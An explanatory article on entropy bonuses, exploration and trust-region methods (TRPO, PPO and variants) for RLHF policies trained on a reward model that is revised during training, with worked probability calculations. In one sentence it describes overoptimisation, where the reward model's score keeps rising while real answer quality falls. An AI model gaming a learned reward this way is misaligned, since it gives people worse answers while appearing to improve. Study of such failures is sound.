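# Entropy regularisation and exploration in RLHF when the learned reward changes

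## Training a policy on a reward that is still being learned

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily specify. People choose the better of two outputs from the system, over many such pairs. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains on the reward model's scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. The method has since become best known for its use on language models such as the one behind ChatGPT.

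In most reinforcement learning the reward is a fixed rule, such as a game's scoring system, but in RLHF it is an estimate that developers often keep revising while the system trains. By the time they revise it, the system may have narrowed its behaviour to whatever scored well earlier. If the revised reward model gives higher scores to behaviour the system no longer tries, training has almost nothing to reinforce. One response is entropy regularisation, which adds a term to the training objective that rewards the system for staying partly random. Christiano and colleagues adjusted such a term in their robot experiments because the reward was changing.

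### From comparisons to a trained policy

The system in training is the policy, π for short. Given a situation, it assigns a probability to every possible action and samples one. For a language model the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or a piece of a word. (Many implementations treat the whole answer as a single action, which simplifies the bookkeeping.)

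Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy acted in its environment and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updated it to raise the predicted reward. The second took pairs of one- to two-second clips from that behaviour and sent them to a person for comparison. The third refitted the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far and passed the new version back to the policy. With language models, people compare written answers to the same prompt, and developers often run the stages one after another.

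The fitting step nearly always uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for inferring strengths from pairwise contests. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that A wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the comparisons. Since only the gap enters the formula, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. People also slip, even on obvious cases, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random.

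The policy then learns by policy gradient. In the form most RLHF code uses, the update is

Δθ ∝ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s),

where θ stands for the policy's weights, s for the situation and a for the action it sampled. The gradient on the right points in the direction that makes the sampled action more likely. The factor A(s, a), the advantage, sets the size and sign of the step: it measures how much better the action did than the policy's average in the same situation. Lambert derives the rule from the identity ∇p = p ∇ log p, which turns the gradient of an expected reward into an average over samples. The algorithm therefore needs only the scores of outputs that the policy actually produced. It also gets no direct information about any others.

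Suppose a policy gives answer X with probability 0.9 and answer Y with probability 0.1, and a reward model scores them 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.9, so X has an advantage of +0.1 and Y has an advantage of −0.9. If retraining swaps the scores, the average drops to 0.1 and Y's advantage becomes +0.9. The policy still produces Y about once in ten samples, so the correction starts at once. If the policy had already moved to probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, Y would appear only about once in a thousand samples and X's advantage would be only −0.001, so the correction would be much slower.

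That calculation assumes an exact average. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is often used to train models to reason, estimates the average from the scores of several answers to the same prompt. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting this average from the answer's score and dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. If all the answers are the same, they get the same score, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

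### Measuring randomness and distance

Entropy puts a number on how spread out the policy's choices are. For a policy over actions a,

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a).

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when one action is certain and greatest when all actions are equally likely. The table shows the entropy of three policies that choose between two answers, and the chance that sixteen samples contain the rarer answer at least once. The last column shows the size of the expected policy gradient when the two rewards differ by 1. For a policy that turns raw scores into probabilities with a softmax, this equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of either answer.

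| Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Rarer answer appears in 16 samples | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | over 99.9% | 0.25 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.325 | 81% | 0.09 |
| 0.999 / 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.6% | 0.001 |

The policy loses more than half its entropy between the first row and the second, but this does little harm. The third row shows entropy collapse. A policy in that state can still shift towards the alternative in principle, but the expected gradient is 250 times weaker than at an even split, and most batches contain no example of the alternative.

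The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ μ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / μ(a)).

The KL divergence KL(π‖μ) is never negative, and it is infinite if π gives any probability to an action that μ rules out; *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) sets out both properties. The order of the two distributions matters. If π is 0.9/0.1 and μ is 0.5/0.5, the divergence is 0.368 nats, and swapping them gives 0.511 nats. RLHF uses the divergence to limit how far a single update may move the policy and to penalise drift from a frozen copy of the original model.

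Both measures are more complicated for language models because an answer consists of hundreds of choices. The probability of an answer is the product of its next-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) shows that, for texts of a fixed length, the KL divergence between two models' texts is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Entropy adds up in the same way. Practitioners cannot compute either quantity exactly over all possible texts, so they estimate both from samples. For entropy, they usually report the average per position, which is called token entropy.

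Average token entropy does not show where a policy is uncertain. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy across more than a million tokens that the language model Qwen3-8B generated while solving competition mathematics. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at about half the positions and above 0.672 nats, close to the value for a coin toss, at only 20%. The uncertain positions tended to hold words such as "however", "since" and "suppose", where the reasoning could go several ways, while the near-certain ones often completed a word or an expression. Two policies with the same average token entropy could therefore differ considerably in how many lines of reasoning they still try.

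*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a training run of a search agent in which token entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and interprets the fall as the agent ceasing to explore. The agent may have stopped exploring, but a 500-token answer at 0.070 nats per token still has 35 nats of entropy in total, as much as an even choice among about 10¹⁵ texts. Token entropy doesn't show whether those texts make different arguments or the same argument in different words. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), token entropy collapsed during training of a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model, while semantic entropy, a measure of variety in meaning, stayed high and tracked accuracy on held-out problems. That result covers only one model and one kind of task, but it is reason enough to treat falling token entropy as a warning and then look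 at the answers themselves.

### How the reward changes

"Non-stationary reward" covers several different events, and a remedy for one of them need not help with another.

The reward model may change during a run. In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues updated it continually, asking for comparisons at a rate that fell in inverse proportion to the training steps elapsed. New evidence therefore arrived fastest early on, when the policy was close to random and had least to unlearn. For Atari, they still trained the reward model for 200 passes before the policy started learning, to make it less likely that the policy would irreversibly learn something bad from an untrained reward model. In recent work on language models, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model and then the policy after every batch of 64 prompts. *The Flip Side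 of RLHF* (2026) also updates the reward model mid-run, using the policy's own answers and the scores they received.

In iterated RLHF, the reward changes only between rounds. Developers collect comparisons on the current policy's answers, refit the reward model to the enlarged dataset, train the policy again and repeat. How much each change disrupts the policy depends on which weights the next round starts from. In the periodic version that Asghari and colleagues tested, each round restarted both the policy and the reward model from their original weights, so the policy never had to unlearn behaviour learned under an older reward. Continuing from the latest policy saves computation, but the next round then starts with whatever entropy that policy has left.

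Freezing the reward model would give the policy a fixed target, but developers keep updating it because a frozen model becomes less accurate as the policy changes. The model is most accurate on answers like those in its training data, and the policy moves away from those answers as it improves. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that when the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, training may not reach the best policy even with unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers. The reward model's score can then keep rising while the real quality of the answers falls, a failure known as overoptimisation.

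Scores can also change without any change in which output is judged better. The Bradley–Terry model does not fix their zero point, and Christiano and colleagues normalised theirs to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. Adding a constant to every score is harmless, because it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the average to get the advantage. Doubling the scores, however, doubles the policy gradient, so an entropy term with an unchanged coefficient has half as much relative weight. GRPO avoids this by dividing by the standard deviation. Rewards based on rankings can drift more subtly. *RRC* (2026) analyses a reward that counts how many comparison answers an output beats. The same output earns less as the policy improves if those answers come from the current policy, but its reward stays the same if they come from a fixed model.

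Finally, developers may replace the task or the grader, for instance by moving from general conversation to programming or by using a different reward model. This is probably the most disruptive change, because it can reverse the ranking of many outputs at once, whereas refitting the reward model on a few hundred extra comparisons usually leaves most of the ranking intact.

### Evidence from answers a program can check

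Much of the recent research on entropy in language models uses a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer and there is no reward model. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known solution and 0 otherwise. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) also studies entropy in RLVR, as its title indicates.

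RLVR samples from and updates the policy in much the same way as RLHF, so findings about how updates reduce entropy should largely carry over. Two differences limit which other findings do. First, Lambert notes that many RLVR projects turn off the penalty for drifting from the original model, which is one of the restraints RLHF normally places on the policy. Second, the checker applies the same rule throughout training. An RLVR run can therefore show that a policy lost its variety and then stopped improving, but not whether it would have followed a reward that changed direction, unless the experimenters change the reward on purpose.

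### Two jobs for exploration

Exploration means trying outputs that the policy does not currently favour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, its only purpose is to find outputs that score well so that training can reinforce them. In RLHF, people also compare the policy's outputs to train the reward model, so exploration also affects what the reward model can learn.

In one variant of the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training rather than throughout. The resulting Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) makes the general point that the coverage of a fixed set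 of comparisons limits what training can achieve, and that fresh data from the current policy can extend that coverage.

Low entropy directly hurts this second job. If the policy gives the same answer twice, the score gap is zero whatever the reward model's weights are, so the comparison doesn't change them. Near-duplicates are little better. For a prompt asking whether a remark was positive or negative, Asghari and colleagues show one pair of sampled answers reading "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and another reading "positive" and "Neutral." Only the second pair gives a rater something to decide. Developers can get some variety through how they sample. Asghari and colleagues drew each token from the five most likely when producing answers for comparison, and took the single most likely when testing the finished policy. Sampling from the top five helps only while the alternatives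 have some probability left, since a token with probability 0.999 will be chosen nearly every time under either rule.

The two jobs can also conflict. An answer that would greatly improve the reward model may be a poor answer, and a policy can vary its wording endlessly without producing a pair worth a rater's time. An entropy bonus rewards any randomness, useful or not. Does such a bonus keep a policy able to adapt when the reward changes, or does a fixed reference model, a different update rule or a deliberate choice of what to try work better?

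## The claim that trust-region methods explore too little after the reward changes

The argument for an entropy bonus in RLHF began as a brief remark about trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Christiano and colleagues, who used TRPO for their simulated robots, wrote that it "relies on the trust region to ensure adequate exploration" and may therefore explore too little when the reward function is changing. They cited no experiment for this. Whether the claim holds depends on what a trust region restricts and how that restriction affects a policy when the reward change reverses which of two answers is better.

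### Limits on a single update

A policy-gradient algorithm collects a batch of actions from the current policy, π_old, and uses it to compute a new policy. The batch says little about policies that behave very differently from π_old, so a large update is a gamble. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, limited the gamble by solving a constrained problem:

maximise E[ (π(a | s) / π_old(a | s)) · A(s, a) ]

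subject to E[ KL(π_old(· | s) ‖ π(· | s)) ] ≤ δ.

The fraction is the probability ratio, which equals 1 for an action that is as likely as before and 2 for one that has become twice as likely. The quantity in the first line increases when the policy raises the ratio of actions with a positive advantage. The second line limits the KL divergence, averaged over situations, to at most δ.

The constraint comes from a theorem about safe improvement. Schulman, Levine and colleagues proved that the new policy's true expected reward is at least its estimated value minus C times the largest KL divergence in any situation, where

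C = 4γ · A_max / (1 − γ)².

A_max is the largest advantage in absolute value, and γ is the discount rate, which sets how much later rewards count. An algorithm that maximises this lower bound at every update never makes the policy worse. But at γ = 0.995, the discount rate that Christiano and colleagues used for their robots, C is about 159,000 times the largest advantage, so the policy would hardly move. TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, and the largest divergence with the average one. This allows steps large enough to be useful but loses the strict guarantee. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the theorem for language models with checkable answers and limits the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the new policy to the old.

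This derivation assumes a single reward function and does not address exploration. Every update in a series can improve the policy under one reward yet make it worse under the next.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaces the constraint with a change to the objective. Writing r for the probability ratio, PPO maximises

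E[ min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ].

The clip function returns r if r lies inside the range and the nearer end of the range otherwise. With the suggested value ε = 0.2, raising the ratio of an action with a positive advantage above 1.2 no longer increases the objective, so the gradient there is zero. The same is true of lowering the ratio below 0.8 for an action with a negative advantage. If the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient still pushes the ratio back.

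These limits help when the reward is fixed. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues trained policies on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without any limit on the update, the average score was −0.39, because one task scored far below the random policy. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and an adaptive KL penalty with a target divergence of 0.01 per update averaged 0.74. None of these runs used an entropy bonus, though the full PPO objective includes an optional one "to ensure sufficient exploration".

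### What Christiano and colleagues changed and what they tested

Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods, including the trust-region method TRPO, for a changing reward because such methods had already worked in imitation learning, where the reward also changes. They kept settings that had worked for ordinary reinforcement learning, adjusting only TRPO's entropy bonus. Its coefficient was 0.01 on every robot task except Swimmer, where it was 0.001. They normalised the predicted rewards to a standard deviation of 1.

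In this line of work, a robot's policy usually outputs a Gaussian distribution for each motor command. Doubling the standard deviation of one command adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of entropy, which is worth 0.007 units of reward at an entropy coefficient of 0.01. A bonus that small would rarely outweigh a clear difference in reward. It could matter where the reward barely distinguishes between actions, because it may be the only consistent pressure on the standard deviation there.

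The Atari experiments used advantage actor-critic, which has no trust region. The entropy coefficient was also 0.01, the standard setting, but the predicted rewards had a standard deviation of only 0.05. Relative to the reward, the bonus was therefore twenty times as large as on most of the robot tasks. The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the trust region.

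Christiano and colleagues tested six other modifications but did not list a run without the entropy bonus. They chose comparisons at random, used one reward predictor instead of several, collected all comparisons at the start, removed a regularisation term, showed raters single frames, and fitted the reward model to true scores instead of comparisons. Their comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning can't isolate the bonus's effect either. In the appendix, they write that they added the bonus "when learning from the reward predictor", which suggests that the runs on the true reward went without it. If so, the two sets of runs differed in both reward and bonus. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the runs on a learned reward did slightly better than those on the true one. Christiano and colleagues thought the learned reward might be better shaped for learning, but the extra randomness could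 also have contributed.

The 2017 paper explains the reason for adding an entropy bonus but doesn't measure its effect. The reasoning is plausibly that TRPO starts from a nearly random policy and narrows it slowly, so the policy tries many actions before it settles. That initial randomness is often enough when the reward is fixed, but if the reward changes, the policy may lose most of it while training on an early version of the reward model that later turns out to be wrong.

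### Three causes of slow recovery

The collapsed policy described earlier gives two answers with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001. If retraining the reward model swaps their scores, so that the rare answer earns 1 and the common one 0, three separate things slow the policy's recovery.

The policy rarely samples the answer it has to learn about. A batch of 64 samples has a 6.2% chance (1 − 0.999⁶⁴) of containing that answer, so the first example takes about 16 batches on average.

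The expected gradient, p(1 − p), is also small, about 90 times smaller than if the good answer still had a probability of 0.1. This overlaps with the sampling problem, since the gradient is small largely because the good answer has so little weight in the average. But a batch of 6,400 samples would almost certainly contain the good answer without making the expected gradient any larger. TRPO largely avoids the problem of small gradients because it maximises a linear approximation of its objective. The maximum always lies at the edge of the trust region, so TRPO takes a full-sized step however weak the gradient is.

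Finally, the table shows how high the good answer's probability can rise in one update that moves the policy as far as the update limit allows.

| Current probability | After one update clipped at ε = 0.2 | After one update with a KL limit of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0012 | 0.0135 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.148 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.570 |

For an even policy, the KL limit is slightly the stricter of the two. For a rare answer it is far looser, because multiplying a tiny probability by 13 changes the distribution as a whole very little. Clipping ignores the distribution as a whole and allows every answer the same 20%. (The direction of the KL divergence matters too. With the same budget measured from the new policy to the old, the first row would reach about 0.0082.)

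If these steps are repeated, the good answer needs 35 updates to pass a probability of 0.5 under clipping (1.2³⁴ is about 492 and 1.2³⁵ is about 591) and 11 under the KL limit. Each update also needs the good answer to appear in the batch. Samples of the bad answer push the policy in the right direction too, but in this example each has about a millionth of the effect of one sample of the good answer. If the policy doesn't change when a batch of 64 lacks the good answer, recovery takes about 117 batches on average under clipping and 27 under the KL limit.

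Sixteen of those 27 batches pass before the first example appears. After that, the KL limit hardly slows learning. In this discrete case, then, TRPO is delayed mainly because the policy had already lost its variety when the reward changed, while PPO's clipping adds a long, separate delay.

Robot control, which Christiano and colleagues were writing about, is different because the size of the permitted step depends directly on how much randomness is left. This fits their 2017 remark well. If an update shifts the mean of a Gaussian policy by d and leaves its spread σ unchanged, the KL divergence is d²/(2σ²), so a limit of 0.01 allows the mean to move by at most 0.14σ. A policy with a spread of 1 can shift its mean by one unit in eight updates, but a policy whose spread has shrunk to 0.1 needs 71. The same limit allows the spread to shrink by about 9% per update, so it can fall tenfold in 24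 updates. The policy could recover faster by first widening its spread, by up to about 11% per update, but only if its samples reach far enough to show that a wider spread is better.

### When clipping moves the policy away from the best action

In the two-answer example, clipping slows the recovery but the policy still moves in the right direction. With three or more actions, it can move in the wrong direction. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) analyses a bandit problem, in which the policy repeatedly picks one of several actions (arms) and receives that arm's reward. Its example has three arms with rewards of 1, 0.5 and −50, which the policy initially chooses with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

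In their simplified version of PPO, the policy samples one arm per update. If the reward is positive, the arm's probability rises by the full 20% and the other two give up equal shares to pay for it. If the reward is negative, the arm loses 20% and the others share the gain. Three things can happen to the best arm:

- The policy samples the best arm, with a probability of 0.2, and its probability rises to 0.24.
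- The policy samples the mediocre arm, with a probability of 0.6. That arm rises from 0.6 to 0.72, and the best arm falls to 0.14.
- The policy samples the terrible arm, with a probability of 0.2, and the best arm rises to 0.22.

After one update, the policy's average probability of choosing the best arm is 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.22 = 0.176, down from 0.2 at the start. The mediocre arm gains because the policy samples it three times as often as the best arm, and because a 20% rise adds 0.12 to its probability but only 0.04 to the best arm's.

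Wang, He and colleagues' theorem generalises this. The best arm's expected probability falls at every update if the number of arms times the squared probability of the best arm is less than a second quantity. That quantity is the sum of squared probabilities over the other arms with positive rewards, minus the sum over the arms with negative rewards. In the example the two sides are 0.12 and 0.32, so the condition holds. A policy trained on an older reward is the kind of starting point the theorem describes, since it strongly prefers something that used to be best and may still be passable.

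The result depends heavily on its assumptions, though. The simplified update raises an arm's probability by 20% whether its reward is 0.5 or 1, and it uses the raw reward where real PPO uses the advantage. The second simplification matters most. In the example, the terrible arm pulls the average reward down to −9.5, so the mediocre arm would also have a positive advantage. But once the policy has nearly stopped choosing the terrible arm, the average lies between 0.5 and 1, so the mediocre arm's advantage is negative and an accurate update lowers its probability. The theorem also doesn't require probabilities to stay between 0 and 1. Three draws of the mediocre arm in a row would take the best arm's probability below zero, so the calculated drop to about 0.001 after six updates is less reliable than the first step.

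Wang, He and colleagues also ran PPO itself on this problem, from random starting weights, and on a second problem with a continuous range of actions. PPO got stuck on an inferior action in three of ten runs on the first problem and two of ten on the second. An ordinary policy gradient without clipping found the best action, so they attributed PPO's failures to its fixed clipping range. Ten runs per problem is a small sample, but the comparison isolates the effect of clipping better than the theorem does.

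Their remedy, TRGPPO, gives each action its own range. The upper end is the largest ratio X that a KL limit of δ would allow for an action with probability p, and for discrete actions it solves

(1 − p) · log((1 − p) / (1 − pX)) − p · log X = δ.

The clipping range is never narrower than PPO's. At δ = 0.01, an action's probability of 0.001 could grow by a factor of 13.5 in one update (first row of the table above). At a probability of 0.5, the equation gives a factor of only 1.14, so PPO's usual limit of 1.2 applies.

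TRGPPO earned a higher average reward than PPO on five of six simulated robot tasks, and its entropy stayed higher during training. Widening PPO's clipping range to ε = 0.6 for every action failed on most of the tasks, so the benefit seems to come from loosening the limit for rare actions while holding the overall divergence steady. These experiments show that clipping can trap a policy after a bad start, but they all used a fixed reward and didn't test whether the same happens when the reward changes midway.

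Ma (2022), in *Entropy Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, takes it as given that hard trust-region constraints suppress exploration, and reports that adding an entropy term improved both TRPO and PPO on simulated robot tasks, with five runs per task. This supports using the entropy term but doesn't show that the trust region caused the problem, because extra randomness might have helped an algorithm without a trust region just as much. The reward again stayed the same throughout, so the experiments didn't test exploration after a reward change.

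### How much entropy an update can remove

If TRPO does rely on its trust region for exploration, the protection has to come from slowing the loss of entropy. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derived a limit on that loss for PPO. In any one situation,

(1 − ε_low) · H_old ≤ H_new ≤ (1 + ε_high) · H_old,

where ε_low and ε_high set the lower and upper ends of the clipping range. With both at 0.2, one update can remove at most a fifth of the entropy.

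The proof requires the ratio to stay inside the range for every action, including those the policy did not sample. It also requires discrete actions, because it relies on the logarithm of a probability never being positive. A continuous density can exceed 1, which makes its logarithm positive. The bound therefore suits language models choosing tokens but does not cover robots with Gaussian policies.

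If every update removes the maximum fifth of the policy's entropy, ten updates remove about 89% of it (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real updates usually remove less. For example, a policy that moves from 0.5/0.5 to 0.6/0.4 loses only 3% of its entropy. Losses come closer to the limit as the policy narrows. If the probability of the rarer answer in a 0.9/0.1 policy falls by a fifth ten times in a row, it ends at 0.011, and the policy has lost 82% of its entropy.

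The upper half of the bound restricts recovery in the same way. The collapsed policy from the earlier example has 0.0079 nats of entropy. Even with the maximum 20% increase at every update, it would need at least 21 updates to get back to the 0.325 nats of a 0.9/0.1 policy.

Usually nothing in the objective does. A trust region measures distance from the most recent policy and has no memory of earlier, more varied ones. Once the policy has narrowed, the narrow policy becomes the centre of the next trust region, and the limit then works against moving away from it. If every sampled answer earns the same score, the policy can stay where it is indefinitely. So a trust region slows the loss of entropy and does not restore it. PPO's habit of making several updates from each batch also tends to speed up the collapse in practice, according to Petrenko and colleagues. (Some recent methods for language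 models allow larger rises than falls in probability for this reason.)

### Whether clipping restricts the policy at all

PPO does not keep every ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, although much of the argument so far assumes it does. Clipping removes an action's own contribution to pushing its ratio further out, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) also describes it, but this only approximates a trust region. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019), an earlier paper from the group behind TRGPPO, explains that the network's weights affect many actions and situations at once, so the gradient from the rest of the batch can keep pushing a ratio outward after its own gradient has vanished. The paper proposes a "rollback" term that pulls a ratio back once it leaves the range.

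At the start of an update every ratio equals 1, so clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, however large that step is. Clipping restricts only later steps on the same batch, so a developer who takes a single gradient step per batch is in effect running PPO without clipping. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to track the KL divergence during training, because destructive changes to the policy can happen even with clipping.

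It is also unclear how much clipping contributes to PPO's results. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared PPO with TRPO and traced most of PPO's advantage to "code-level optimizations", implementation details that papers mention briefly or omit. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they found that PPO performed just as well without clipping, and that TRPO matched PPO once it had the same optimizations. This seems to contradict the original PPO experiments, where removing the limit was disastrous. The most likely explanation is that other settings, such as a learning rate that falls during training, can keep updates small without clipping.

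This weakens the prediction of exactly 35 updates. A real policy might recover faster because its ratios overshoot the range, or more slowly because its learning rate never takes it to the edge. It does less to show that PPO explores enough, because a ratio leaves the range when other parts of the batch happen to push it outward, and that push may favour the new best answer or one of its rivals. The sampling problem also remains. Fixes that make the limit stricter would slow recovery. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* argues that a strong enough rollback would keep the ratio inside the range. The 35 updates would then be a true minimum. Zhu and Rosendo (2020), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Smoothed Algorithm*, also replaced PPO's abrupt cut-off with a function meant to restrict updates more accurately, and reported better and more stable performance on robot tasks. For them, as for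 most of this literature, the problem with PPO was that its updates were too loose.

### Slow updates and unreliable reward models

The delay is also useful, because fast recovery is desirable only if the new reward is right, and in RLHF it may not be. A reward model refitted on a few hundred comparisons can misrank answers that the previous model ranked correctly. Christiano and colleagues worried about this, so they trained the Atari reward model before the policy and collected a quarter of the comparisons for the robot tasks from an untrained policy. They also found that training on learned rewards tended to be less stable than training on the true ones.

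Clipping policy updates protects against brief errors in the reward model but only delays the damage from lasting ones. Suppose a policy gives a good answer with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1, and a faulty reward model reverses their scores. If each update can raise the bad answer's probability by at most 20%, the first raises it to 0.12. If the next version of the reward model corrects the error, the policy has lost almost nothing. If the error instead lasts for ten such updates, the probability of the bad answer reaches 0.62.

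The protection is much stronger for a policy that has already collapsed. A reward model that wrongly favours an answer whose probability is 0.001 would have to keep doing so for 35 clipped updates before that answer became the more likely one. But the change takes the same 35 updates when the reward model is right. Because the limit slows corrections and errors equally, its value depends on how often a revised reward model is more accurate than the previous one and on how long its errors persist. Small steps help most when developers refit the reward model after every batch, since they can then expect errors to disappear quickly. Developers who refit it once per round, on thousands of new comparisons, have more reason to want the policy to follow it.

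An entropy bonus is meant to keep alternative answers from becoming rare, while leaving in place the limit on each update and the protection that limit gives. An answer that still has a probability of 0.1 when the reward changes appears in almost every batch of 64 and needs nine clipped updates to pass 0.5.

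## The case for an entropy bonus

A policy that maximises reward alone has no reason to keep trying an answer once another looks better, so it can settle early on the wrong one. An entropy bonus rewards randomness itself, so the policy keeps trying alternatives that earn only slightly less reward. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, a paper on robot control, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) argue that such a policy explores more widely while still giving up on clearly unpromising options, and that it chooses equally often among actions that look equally good. How often the policy tries an alternative depends on the entropy coefficient α and on how much less reward the alternative earns.

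### The best policy under the new objective

For a single choice among answers, the objective with an entropy bonus is

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) + α · H(π) = Σ π(a) · [r(a) − α log π(a)].

In the second form, the bonus looks like extra reward for unlikely answers. An answer with a probability of 0.001 earns 6.9α on top of its score, and an answer with a probability of 0.999 earns only 0.001α. To find the best policy, set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero, using a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1:

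r(a) − α log π(a) − α − λ = 0.

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Σ exp(r(b)/α).

This is the only maximum, because the objective is concave in the probabilities. With two answers and α = 1, the formula is the same as the Bradley–Terry model's, so the policy would give answer A with the same probability that the reward model predicts a person would prefer it to the other answer. With a smaller α, the policy gives the higher-reward answer more often.

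The odds between two answers depend only on the reward gap divided by α. If the rewards are 1 and 0, the worse answer has a probability of 1/(1 + exp(1/α)). The policy gives it about once in 8 samples at α = 0.5, once in 56 at α = 0.25 and once in 22,000 at α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, the coefficient in most of the 2017 robot experiments, the policy gives it about once in 3 × 10⁴³ samples. With a coefficient that small, the policy gives the worse answer often only when the two rewards are nearly equal. For example, an answer that scores 0.02 below its rival has a probability of 12%.

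When the gap is clear, a small bonus can therefore help only by slowing the policy's approach to its optimum. Suppose the policy stores one raw score per answer, starts with equal probabilities, and follows the exact gradient with a learning rate of 1. Without a bonus, the worse answer's probability takes about 500 updates to fall to 0.001. Setting α = 0.01 hardly delays this, to about 535 updates, but α = 0.1 gives a useful delay, to nearly 1,300.

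The bonus is also better at preventing collapse than at reversing it. Write p for the probability of the better answer. The gradient on its raw score is

p(1 − p) · [1 − α log(p/(1 − p))],

so the factor p(1 − p), which makes the reward's gradient vanish in a narrow policy, shrinks the bonus's gradient too. At 0.999/0.001 the bonus pushes the policy towards variety about 29 times less strongly than at 0.9/0.1.

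### Why robots get more from a small bonus

The entropy of a Gaussian policy with standard deviation σ is log σ plus a constant, so an entropy bonus with weight α pushes log σ up with a constant force α, however narrow the policy has become. The reward's opposing force weakens as the policy narrows. If the reward is −k(a − a*)²/2, where a* is the best action, it pushes log σ down with a force of kσ². The two forces balance at σ = √(α/k).

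The spread thus falls with the square root of α, while the share of a worse discrete answer falls exponentially. The table compares the two for k = 1, where an error of one unit reduces the reward by half a unit. The last column applies the earlier calculation for TRPO with a KL limit of 0.01 and a fixed spread.

| α | Worse of two answers (rewards 1 and 0) | Gaussian spread σ | Updates to move the mean by one unit |
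|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 8 | 0.71 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 1 in 56 | 0.50 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 22,000 | 0.32 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 3 × 10⁴³ | 0.10 | 71 |

The Gaussian policy also loses little reward by varying its actions. Its expected loss is kσ²/2, which equals α/2 for each motor command whatever the value of k, or 0.005 at α = 0.01. By contrast, sampling the worse of two discrete answers one time in ten reduces expected reward by 0.1 and requires a coefficient of about 0.46. The coefficient of 0.01 that Christiano and colleagues used could therefore have had a real effect on their robots, even though it would have almost no effect on a choice between two clearly different answers.

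This comparison depends on the reward being quadratic. If the reward does not depend on a motor command, nothing offsets the bonus and the spread of that command grows without limit.

### Entropy now and entropy later

Most policy-gradient methods apply the bonus only to the current choice. Haarnoja and colleagues place PPO in this group, along with A3C, the asynchronous version of the actor-critic method that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy maximises the sum of rewards and entropies over the whole episode:

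Σₜ E[ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α · H(π(· | sₜ)) ].

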